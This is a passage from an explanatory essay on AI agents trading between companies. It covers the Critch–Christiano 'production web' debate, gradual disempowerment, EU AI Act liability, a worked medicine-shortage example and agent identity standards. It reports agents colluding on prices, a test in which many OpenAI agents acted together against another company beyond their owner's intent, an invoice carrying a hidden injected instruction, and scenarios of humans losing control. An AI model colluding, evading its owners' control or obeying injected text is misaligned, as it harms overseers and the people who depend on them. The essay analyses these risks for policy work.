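Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what the people they work for want), disagreed with Critch in the comments below the essay. He asked why a company that served its shareholders would pursue production for its own sake. He argued that it could automate everything, trade as quickly as its rivals and still use its wealth as its shareholders wished. If the directors were worried, an automated chief executive that served them would explain what was going on. If people ran short of food, it would work as hard to secure food as electricity.

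None of this happens in the story, so Christiano concluded that the problem was that the individual AI systems were not aligned with their owners. The story gives some support for this conclusion, because it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce effective business practices.

In his reply, Critch describes how an AI chief executive that starts out well aligned could still end up in this scenario. At first, the software regularly reviews its decisions with the board. These reviews slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them, even after the software warns that its decisions will drift away from what the directors want. Each board wants the others to stop cutting reviews, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

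Two coffee wholesalers could easily fall into this trap. If both hold weekly reviews, they share the market. If one drops its reviews and answers customers a day sooner, it takes most of the business. Once the other does the same, they share the market again, but neither board has much control any more.

Critch also prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because tiny flaws can add up. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners want and the losses compound. Then 90% is left after 1,000 decisions and 37% after 10,000. A board that reviewed and corrected the software after every 1,000 decisions would never drop below 90%, so giving up the reviews does more damage than the small flaw in each decision.

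Christiano was not persuaded. He sees a system that keeps the board happy with each decision while moving ever further from what the board really wants as a clear case of misalignment. This part of the dispute is partly about what "misalignment" means, but it affects what researchers should do. Christiano would put more effort into making individual systems trustworthy. Critch thinks companies already have good reasons to pay for that, and would rather have additional researchers work on how AI-run companies and countries can reach agreements.

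### How fast people would fall behind

They also disagreed about how much a company loses by looking after people. Critch expected that organisations that only accumulate resources would outcompete those that also spend on human ends. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. In his example, someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99% loses about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

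A simple formula shows how much depends on the savings rate. If wealth grows in proportion to how much of their income owners reinvest, then by the time a company that reinvests everything has grown G-fold, an owner who reinvests a share s has grown:

G^s

| Share of income reinvested | Growth while the company grows 10,000-fold | Size relative to the company, if they started equal |
|---|---|---|
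| 95% | 6,300-fold | 63% |
| 75% | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

By this formula, the saver in Christiano's example would lose about 31% of their share, so his estimate was cautious. However, he estimated the actual global savings rate at only about 25%. People who kept saving at that rate would become ten times richer, but the company would be a thousand times their size.

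Whether this would harm them depends on what they still had to buy. Families that own their farmland could keep growing food, but families that rent it could lose it to a company with a thousand times their money. The danger comes from insecure property and political weakness as well as from slow growth. Christiano also thought that insecure property rights or war were the most obvious ways such competition could do harm, and pointed out that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than these differences in growth do.

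*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how people could lose their property and influence through politics. In this story, language models handle most business correspondence in many sectors by 2026. Robots become popular companions, and some countries grant them legal rights and ban owning sufficiently intelligent ones, which they consider slavery. From 2030, robots work for themselves and become the majority of producers, consumers and voters. Solar panels then earn more than farms, and most people starve, although nobody intended to kill them.

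This answers Christiano's question about why owners stop receiving the profits, since the law in many countries no longer lets them own the machines. But it raises the question of why voters in many countries would give up their own power within a few years. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as possible but avoidable.

### Whether governments would stop it

Another researcher in the discussion, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would stand by. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together had an economy of more than $40 trillion, and China had one of more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. Both sides have regulated companies and gone to war over threats much smaller than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest about the danger, a few governments could agree on limits and enforce them, even if doing so slowed growth considerably.

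Critch's personal estimate, which was not based on a calculation, was a chance of at least 10% that competition between two or more cultures would lead them to gradually give up control of their technology this century, until humanity died out. He also described a case that Shulman's argument might not cover. A group within one country might come to favour efficiency over human control so gradually that no leader saw a reason to call for negotiations, and rival countries might then copy the group to keep up.

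### Where Critch and Christiano agree

Neither Christiano nor Critch thinks alignment or cooperation alone is enough. Christiano agreed that the world would be safer if people reached mutually beneficial deals more often, and that aligned AI systems would not automatically be good at bargaining. Critch agreed that better alignment would help. He described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, since such cooperation takes skill at both.

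An example from the discussion shows how the two failures can depend on each other. Two AI systems each give 90% of their weight to people's welfare and 10% to their own company's resources. Suppose either can take 10 units of resources from the other, which costs people 1 unit of welfare. Taking them changes a system's score by:

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = +0.1

Each system therefore takes the resources. When both do, neither company gains anything, people lose 2 units of welfare, and each system scores −1.8. If the scores counted only people's welfare, neither system would take anything. An enforceable agreement between the companies would also prevent the harm, even if both systems kept their flaw.

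Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, likewise observed that the production web and a similar story Christiano published a week later would both stop being plausible if people solved either the alignment problem or the coordination problem. Critch agreed. Their remaining disagreement is about which problem is easier to solve. Several commenters argued that well-aligned AI systems could work out the necessary agreements themselves, but Critch expected companies to hand over control before such agreements were in place.

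The beer game experiments support parts of both views. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, an upgraded agent could benefit its owner while harming the group, as Critch would expect. But the harm was higher storage and backlog costs, which is much less serious than owners losing control of their companies, and sharing information removed the conflict.

### Gradual disempowerment and multi-agent risks

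Two later works extend the argument beyond companies that trade with each other. Critch and Tsimerman summarise the risk described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) as humanity slowly losing control over the large systems it depends on, such as the economy, politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

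In this version, a government could collect most of its taxes from automated companies and start to favour them over its citizens long before those companies formed a sealed network of factories that could survive on its own. Critics object, much as Christiano does, that if each person had an AI system that reliably served them, people could use those systems to notice what was happening and organise against it. This is a good answer for people who own such systems and still have a vote that counts, but a weaker one for people who have neither.

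*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, the systems share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate when people would want them to compete.

The production web scenario requires conflict and collusion at the same time. The companies' boards can't agree to slow down, yet the companies cooperate so well on production that they squeeze people out. Critch argued that a simple goal such as higher output is easier to agree on than a complicated one such as protecting human values. Christiano asked for a concrete example, because a company that freely shared its methods with foreign rivals would usually lose money. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he and Christiano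 didn't settle the point.

The pricing experiments suggest that Critch may be partly right, since rival firms' agents kept prices high without being told to cooperate. But high prices were profitable for the agents' own firms, and the experiments give no evidence that agents would give up profit to help a network grow.

### The scenario's premises and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The production web scenario could happen only if competition pushed people out of nearly every role, the results became too complex to judge, the companies could supply their own physical needs, and owners and governments failed to intervene.

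Competition is pushing people out of some roles, such as negotiating routine restocking terms at Walmart. But a 2026 classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues showed that companies don't always gain by removing people. The scenario also depends on automated companies preferring to deal with each other, and there is hardly any documented trade between different companies' agents that could reveal such a preference.

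There is better evidence that the people in charge could struggle to judge what their agents are doing. In the frozen markets that Lee reported in 2026, a manager who relied on the agents' notes would have thought all was well, but could have seen the problem by looking at the profits. Similarly, at the end of Critch's story, people could measure how much farmland and drinking water is left without understanding the network of companies. Complexity could hide the danger early on, but it is a poor explanation for why nobody would act once food ran short.

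Physical self-sufficiency is the part of the scenario with the least support. Today's purchasing and freight agents handle prices, orders and messages, while people still drive most of the trucks and repair the machines. Recovery from the CrowdStrike failure depended on technicians working by hand, and the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown of 2025 showed how soon suppliers can need outside help. A self-contained network would have no outside suppliers to turn to and could be prone to the sudden collapse that Elliott and colleagues describe. Robots that could mine, build and repair without human help would make self-sufficiency more plausible, and Critch and Tsimerman imagine them doing so by 2029.

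The evidence on whether owners would keep control is mixed. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had acted together against another company during a test. The incident shows that a large group of agents can act together in a way its owner didn't intend. But the agents belonged to one developer, which later contained them, and they ran no factories and had no supplies of their own. This is far from a network of companies that people can't shut down.

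Governments have acted quickly after sudden, visible failures, as with the loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover and the first trading pauses after the flash crash. They have been much slower to build systems, such as the audit trail for US share trading, that could reveal a gradual problem. The production web would be a gradual problem for most of its history, and people would enjoy cheaper goods for much of that time.

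## The EU AI Act and liability law

The European Union has tried to regulate AI before a serious failure occurs. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Cooley, a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time to meet those duties.

The Act distinguishes between the provider of an AI system, which develops it or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a grocer buys a purchasing agent from a software vendor, the vendor is the provider and the grocer is the deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both.

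### Which supply-chain agents count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a safety component of a regulated product that an outside body has to check, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, but does not list ordering stock, choosing suppliers or routing goods.

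The closest entry is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that a safety component can be anything whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The entry doesn't cover an agent that orders medicine, even if the agent fits that description, because food and medicine are not among the listed sectors.

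Even in the listed sectors, few supply-chain agents would qualify. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the entry a "narrow gateway". The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include a system that adjusts traffic lights and an AI pressure sensor in a water network, but exclude a system that forecasts electricity demand.

Another excluded example is a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could mislead companies that act on it and disturb the electricity supply, but excludes the system because it has no direct link to the harm. Purchasing agents would also mostly cause harm indirectly, through the reactions of other companies.

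A vendor can unintentionally bring its product into the high-risk category. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which includes what the vendor's advertising promises. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent marketed as suitable for almost anything can count as high-risk unless the vendor consistently rules out high-risk uses. A carrier's dispatch agent could also be high-risk if it assigns jobs to drivers based on their past behaviour, because the employment entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers this.

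Under the draft guidelines, companies must also assess AI systems with a combined purpose as a whole and can't escape the rules by splitting them up, according to the law firm Freshfields. Arthur Cox, another law firm, adds that this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a hiring system into five harmless-looking agents. But the agents of a retailer, a wholesaler and a carrier probably don't count as one system, since nobody gave them a common purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

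### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| 25, AI value chain | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs | Same dates |
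| 26, use | Deployer | Assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life | 2 August 2026 |
| 73, incident reports | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | 2 August 2026 |

The two dates in August 2026 probably make little difference yet. The article that determines which systems are high-risk is among those the EU postponed, so Articles 72 and 73 will probably bind no one before December 2027.

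Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires that the people overseeing a system can spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For an agent that orders medicine, a reduced mode that continues basic orders would fit this wording better than switching the agent off.

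It is hard to check whether a company has met these requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer understands a system well enough.

Article 26, also in the Commission's edition, requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority.

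The "value chain" in Article 25 means the companies that build an AI system, such as a model developer and the vendor that turns the model into an agent, not the companies in a supply chain. A company can take over the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A water company that adapted a purchasing agent to control emergency shut-offs would become the provider of the new system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original vendor would have to tell the water company about known failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

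CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real AI value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. Article 25 also doesn't apply between companies whose agents merely trade with each other. A wholesaler that sends orders to a factory's agent is not supplying a component of that agent, so neither company owes the other any information under the article.

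The Act requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to describe how the system can interact with other AI systems. Under Article 72, providers must also analyse such interaction "where relevant" when they monitor a system after sale, but the Act gives them no right to demand data from the companies their system trades with. The definition of foreseeable misuse also mentions interaction, but it covers only use outside the intended purpose, and agents can cause harm together while doing what their makers intended. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which could explain what a useful analysis of interaction involves.

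### Three agents and a medicine shortage

Suppose a wholesaler receives 1,050 packs of an antibiotic each week. A pharmacy chain, the retailer in this example, orders 700, and a hospital group orders 350. The hospitals use 50 packs a day and have 50 left when the next delivery arrives on Monday morning. Then infections start to rise, though sales have not yet changed.

| Company | What its agent does | Why the owner approved the rule | What the owner can't see |
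|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | Doubles its order to 1,400 packs when infections rise | It avoids empty shelves | The hospitals' orders |
| Wholesaler | Fills the same share of every order when stock is short | It treats all customers equally | How much stock each customer has |
| Carrier | Holds loads of under 250 packs for up to two days to combine them with other freight | It saves fuel | How urgently the customer needs the load |

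Orders now total 1,750 packs, so the wholesaler's agent fills 60% of each. The pharmacies get 840 packs and the hospitals get 210. The hospitals' load has fallen below 250 packs, so the carrier's agent holds it until Wednesday. The hospitals use their last 50 packs on Monday and have none on Tuesday. The 210 packs then last until early Sunday. Over the week, the hospitals are 90 packs short, while the pharmacies have 140 more than their customers bought.

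No agent malfunctioned or disobeyed its instructions. The hospitals would have had enough if the pharmacies' agent had kept to its usual order, or if the wholesaler's agent had supplied the hospitals first. Without the carrier's delay, the hospitals would still have run short, but on Saturday instead of Tuesday. That would have given them four more days to borrow supplies.

### Who had to oversee the agents, and who had to report

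None of the three agents is high-risk on these facts, so Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to oversee them. The Act gives the owners only a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The wholesaler has a stronger duty under EU medicines law (Directive 2001/83/EC), which requires distributors to ensure appropriate and continued supplies "within the limits of their responsibilities". A regulator could ask whether equal rationing met that duty. The pharmacies' large order and the carrier's delay would be harder to challenge on that basis.

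The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list without a new law. Suppose it added the ordering and delivery of medicine, and the three agents became high-risk. Each company would then have a trained overseer, but the pharmacies' overseer would see a sensible order and the carrier's would see a small load. The wholesaler's overseer would have the best chance of noticing the problem, because the wholesaler can see that it is cutting the hospitals' supply by 40%.

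If a patient died, Article 73 would require an agent's provider to report the death once it suspected that its system had contributed. The report would be due no later than 10 days after the provider or the deployer became aware of the incident. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The rule also covers incidents that an AI system led to only indirectly, so it could apply to all three vendors.

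However, the vendors would first have to learn of the death. The hospitals don't use any of the three agents, so the Act doesn't require them to notify the vendors. Each vendor could also check its own software, find that it had worked as designed, and honestly conclude that it had probably not caused the death.

If all three did report, their reports would go to the authorities of the country where the patient died, who could compare them and see the pattern. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes early warning of harmful patterns as one of the aims of reporting. The shortage would be over by then, but the authorities might prevent another.

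A model developer might also have to report. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a separate article requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to report serious incidents. If all three agents ran on the same model, its developer would be connected to every part of the shortage, though it might know nothing about medicine deliveries.

### Who could be liable

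A patient harmed by the shortage could try to claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. A claimant must show that a product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

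A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so the patient's lawyer could argue that the maker of the wholesaler's agent should have expected pharmacies to order too much when infections rose. The maker could answer that its agent rationed exactly as the wholesaler had asked. No court has applied the directive yet, and it is unclear whether a judge would consider software defective if it worked as intended.

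If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them. This helps when two agents are defective and nobody can tell how much each contributed, but not when each agent, judged separately, was safe enough.

The hospitals couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of emergency supplies, because only individuals can claim under it and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury. They would have to rely on their contracts or on national negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

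The withdrawn directive would probably have made little difference to this case. It could have helped the hospitals gather evidence, but they would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. Without it, the rules on fault differ between EU countries, which matters if the wholesaler, carrier and software vendor are in different countries.

### What contracts can do

The hospitals could have protected themselves most simply with a contract clause requiring the wholesaler to supply them with 350 packs a week before giving any other customer more than usual. The pharmacies would then have received the remaining 700, as many as their customers bought. The load would also have been large enough for the carrier's agent to send it on time. A contract can solve the problem if someone foresees it and has the bargaining power to get the clause.

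Recovering the losses from a failure is more difficult. In an article for manufacturers on Mondaq, the law firm Foley & Lardner warns that standard AI contracts usually limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer has paid, often one year's subscription. They also tend to exclude consequential damages, which are losses that follow from the failure, such as lost production or emergency freight. Suppose the wholesaler has to pay the hospitals €300,000 for emergency supplies and its agent costs €40,000 a year. Under such a contract, the wholesaler would bear at least €260,000 of the loss, and perhaps all of it, even if the vendor was at fault.

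The article recommends negotiating a higher cap and requiring a person to approve actions that exceed set thresholds for value, quantity or route change. In the medicine example, a rule that sent every order above 150% of normal to a buyer would have caught the pharmacies' order, though the buyer might well have approved it. A rule that sent any cut in a hospital's supply to a person would have been more useful, because it would have alerted someone who could see the harm.

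Contracts can also give a company the right to inspect its vendor's records and decision logs. Companies need such terms for ordinary purchasing agents, because the Act's six-month log-retention rule covers only high-risk systems. But the hospitals could obtain this right only from the wholesaler, because they have no contract with the pharmacy chain whose order started the shortage.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

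The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), since programs are usually the work of many people and organisations.

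The medicine shortage raises this problem in two forms. Investigators may be unable to work out who did what, in which case access to logs and the new rules on evidence can help. Or they may reconstruct everything and find that each company behaved acceptably. Better evidence can't settle that case, because the remaining question is whether any company should have had a duty to look beyond its own business.

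When responsibility is unclear, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, a person who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots received much of the blame. They had relied on automation for most of their flying and suddenly had to take control of a confusing situation.

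At the wholesaler, that person could be a night supervisor who approved the 60% deliveries among hundreds of other decisions. The logs would show the supervisor's name next to the decision, but it would take longer to find the pharmacies' order and the rule that produced the decision. A manager looking for a quick explanation might therefore call it human error.

The AI Act could make human overseers more or less likely to be blamed for failures they couldn't control. Article 26 makes the company responsible for assigning oversight, and overseers who have training, time and authority are less likely to take such blame. But a company could assign someone to watch an agent mainly to have someone to blame later. An investigator should therefore ask what information the supervisor had, how long they had to decide, and whether they could have changed the rationing rule.

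### Whether the law should add duties for whoever connects the systems

People who think existing law is enough can point to the priority clause, which would have prevented the shortage at almost no cost. Companies know their own business better than legislators, and a wholesaler that has to compensate its customers has a good reason to change its agent's instructions. Sector rules such as the medicines law already protect some essential goods, and the new product rules cover software and its connections with other products. Foley & Lardner expect contracts and established legal principles to decide disputes over costly mistakes by agents. A further law would add costs to thousands of harmless transactions, and legislators still know little about how agents from different companies fail together.

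The main argument for new duties is that the people harmed are often not parties to the contracts. A patient can't negotiate a priority clause, and the pharmacy chain loses nothing when the hospitals run out. Product liability law requires a defective product, and the AI Act mostly regulates systems one at a time. Supporters of reform could therefore propose requiring whoever connects the agents, such as a trading platform or a software integrator, to test how they behave together, monitor total orders and slow ordering when something looks wrong. Finance has a partial precedent in DORA, which lets European authorities oversee technology providers that many companies share.

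Such a duty makes most sense where one company runs the connection, can see the traffic and can change the rules. It would be much harder to apply to agents that deal with each other by email or ordinary ordering websites, because nobody really connects them. Making every participant responsible for the whole chain would also be unfair, because the carrier can't find out how much antibiotic a hospital has left.

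A narrower duty might suit the medicine case better. If a company uses an agent to ration an essential good, the law could require it to check which customers would be harmed by running out and have a person approve any cuts to their supply. The wholesaler could do this without seeing anyone else's software. It would need to know how much stock the hospitals had left, which they could report with each order.

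## Standards and shared monitoring for agents that trade between companies

A hospital can report its stock with each order only if the wholesaler's agent can read the report and verify that it came from the hospital, which requires both companies' software to follow the same standards. Most existing standards for agents cover a single transaction between two parties. Shared monitoring of a whole supply chain is still largely a proposal.

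### One coffee order, step by step

Suppose the grocer's agent tries to order 40 cases of coffee from a wholesaler it has never dealt with. It first has to find the wholesaler's agent. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in 2025, a company lists its agent's address, skills and login method in a short file called an "agent card". Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in 2024, connects agents to data and tools, so the wholesaler could use it to let other companies' agents search its catalogue. But the wholesaler writes its own card, and neither protocol checks whether the wholesaler delivers on time.

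Each side in a trade needs proof of the other's identity. Website certificates show who controls a web address, and access tokens show that a company has given a program access. But some employees give an agent their own password, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the employee or the agent placed an order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to whoever operates them.

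Even if the wholesaler knows that the agent belongs to the grocer, it doesn't know how much the agent may spend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, uses signed digital statements called mandates. The grocer could sign one that allows its agent to buy up to 40 cases by Friday at no more than €100 each, and the wholesaler could check the signature and the limits before accepting the order. NIST has described a similar idea, a "flight plan" that people approve in advance and that the agent may not leave, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* on the Japanese technology site @IT. NIST is concerned that people who receive constant approval requests start accepting them without reading. A valid mandate can still be unwise. For example, each of the 20 shops that ordered too much coffee after the port strike could have signed a mandate for 60 cases.

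To agree on an offer, the agents have to mean the same thing by terms such as "case". The A2A protocol carries their messages but doesn't specify the commercial content. GS1, the non-profit organisation behind most product barcodes, solved much of this problem long ago. Under its rules, a case of 12 packs and a case of 24 have different item numbers, and its electronic order forms have fields for quantity and delivery date. But agents that bargain in ordinary sentences may not use these numbers or forms.

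The deal becomes a commitment when both sides accept the final terms. Signed mandates can help prove what they agreed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also discusses stronger mechanisms, such as escrow, in which a third party holds the money, and smart contracts, programs that pay automatically once a condition is met. A smart contract needs a reliable source of information about that condition, because software alone can't verify facts such as whether the coffee arrived dry.

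Payment has more new protocols than any other step, but they are designed for shoppers, who usually pay by card straight away. A grocer normally receives an invoice and pays weeks later, so the signed evidence of what it authorised may be more useful to it than faster payment.

Finally, the companies need a record of events, and GS1's EPCIS standard provides a format for one that covers what moved, when, where and why. The wholesaler's entry might record that 40 cases with certain batch numbers left its loading dock at 14:05 as a shipment under the grocer's order number. The current version, from 2022, can also include sensor readings, such as the temperature in the truck. Each company can keep its own records and answer questions from its partners, so nobody has to run a central database.

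With EPCIS, the factory in the earlier example of the late truck could have seen that the first 40 cases were still on the road when the duplicate order arrived. But because EPCIS tracks goods, it would not show why the grocer's agent reordered, and it would normally have no record of an order that a buyer cancels before anything moves.

### Incident numbers, stop signals and notice of new models

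When something goes wrong, each company opens its own case. The grocer logs a missing delivery, the wholesaler a late dispatch and the carrier a breakdown, and nothing connects the three entries. A web standard called Trace Context lets programs pass a tracking number along with each request. It works less well for goods, because the wholesaler combines hundreds of shops' orders into one order to the factory, and no single shop's number can identify the combined order. The first company to notice a problem would need to create a shared incident number that the others add to their own records.

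The standards also lack a stop signal that partners must honour. In A2A, an agent can ask another to cancel a task, but the other may be unable to. A company can cut off a faulty agent's access to its own systems, but *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that the agent can carry on elsewhere. If one wholesaler blocked the grocer's malfunctioning agent, the agent could place the same absurd order with another. A binding stop signal would need strict rules on who may send it, or a competitor could send a false one to halt a rival's purchases.

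A company also doesn't have to tell its partners when it changes the model behind its agent. An A2A agent card includes a version number, but the agent's owner decides when to change that number and doesn't have to name the model. The grocer could test the wholesaler's agent in May and be dealing with a quite different one in June.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how the AI company Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by AI agents in July 2026, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the test that had caused it. Hugging Face had no standard way to find out from the agents' traffic that they belonged to OpenAI and ask it to step in. The two companies learned what had happened only when they connected their investigations. A wholesaler that receives a flood of strange orders through several intermediaries could have the same difficulty finding out whose agents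 are responsible.

### Guidance published and planned in late 2026

| Standard or guidance | State | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten tenets for agent identity | Published October 2026; a practice guide with working examples is still to come | Voluntary |
| Incident practices from three US agencies | Published October 2026; NIST also plans to update its general incident guide | Voluntary |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Published January 2026 | Voluntary |
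| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Published 2023 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| European standards to support the AI Act | Draft on quality management released for comment in October 2025, with others to follow | Voluntary, but following an officially listed standard helps a company show that it meets a binding law |

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February with plans to support industry standards, open protocols and security research. It is meant to speed up the adoption of agents and make them safer. That month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies basic questions, including how to identify an agent and what information should accompany it. It drew more than 600 responses.

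In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented the ten tenets that came out of this work, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only the access it needs, for as long as it needs it. It should also leave a record that it can't alter. NIST wants to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. If a supplier's invoice contained a hidden instruction for the grocer's agent to order 4,000 cases, the agent might be fooled, but a separate program that enforces the order limit would block the order. NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet every tenet.

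NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. NSA and CISA are the US agencies for signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. The document calls the agents "super intelligence", but this has been the US government's official term for AI since September and doesn't mean that they are smarter than people. It recommends limiting agents' communication to intended channels, building ways to stop them quickly and setting up a channel for reports from outsiders.

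Its definition of an incident leaves out much of what could go wrong in a supply chain. A "control incident" occurs only when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or controls. In the medicine shortage, the pharmacies', wholesaler's and carrier's agents all followed their instructions, so there would have been no control incident to report.

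Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. The guidance advises companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, but it is voluntary, so victims have to rely on the agent's operator to follow it. That could change without a new law. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and their definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms.

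Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes NIST's plan for security controls that cover groups of agents as well as single ones. NIST is also looking at how companies should log agents' behaviour and share evidence after an incident, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond.

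Singapore's framework recommends that companies using agents limit what an agent can reach, decide which actions need human approval, and test and monitor the agent. It also recommends testing agents together, which a retailer can do with its own agents but not with its suppliers'. ISO/IEC 42001 likewise covers how one organisation manages its AI.

Industry advice has the same emphasis. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, warn that companies with similar data and decision rules could all turn to the same suppliers at once. Metzger works for SAP, which sells supply chain software. They recommend better data, auditable decisions and clear limits on what agents may do alone. These measures are sensible, but a company that followed all of them still wouldn't know that its competitors' agents were about to turn to the same supplier.

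### Shared infrastructure for agents

Chan and colleagues propose building safety into agents' surroundings as well as into the agents themselves. They compare this to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as trained drivers. Their "agent infrastructure" would link agents to the people or companies behind them, shape how agents deal with each other, and help detect and repair harm.

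Like a car's number plate, an agent's ID could identify a particular running copy of the agent and link to its owner, its certificates and any sub-agents it had created. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it only when necessary. However, thieves could steal IDs or use them to find valuable targets.

A wholesaler could learn from certificates which tools the grocer's agent can use or how often a person reviews its work. But a certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

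Chan and colleagues also suggest "rollbacks", ways of undoing what an agent has done. But sellers can't plan well if customers may undo any order, and buyers might supervise their agents less carefully if someone else paid for the mistakes. They propose making rollbacks part of an insurance policy with a deductible, so that careless owners still bear some of the cost.

Agent IDs and communication protocols matter most between companies, but they are also the hardest measures to introduce because they are useful only if other companies recognise them. A company can benefit from rollbacks and human review even if nobody else adopts them.

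### Controlled markets for agents

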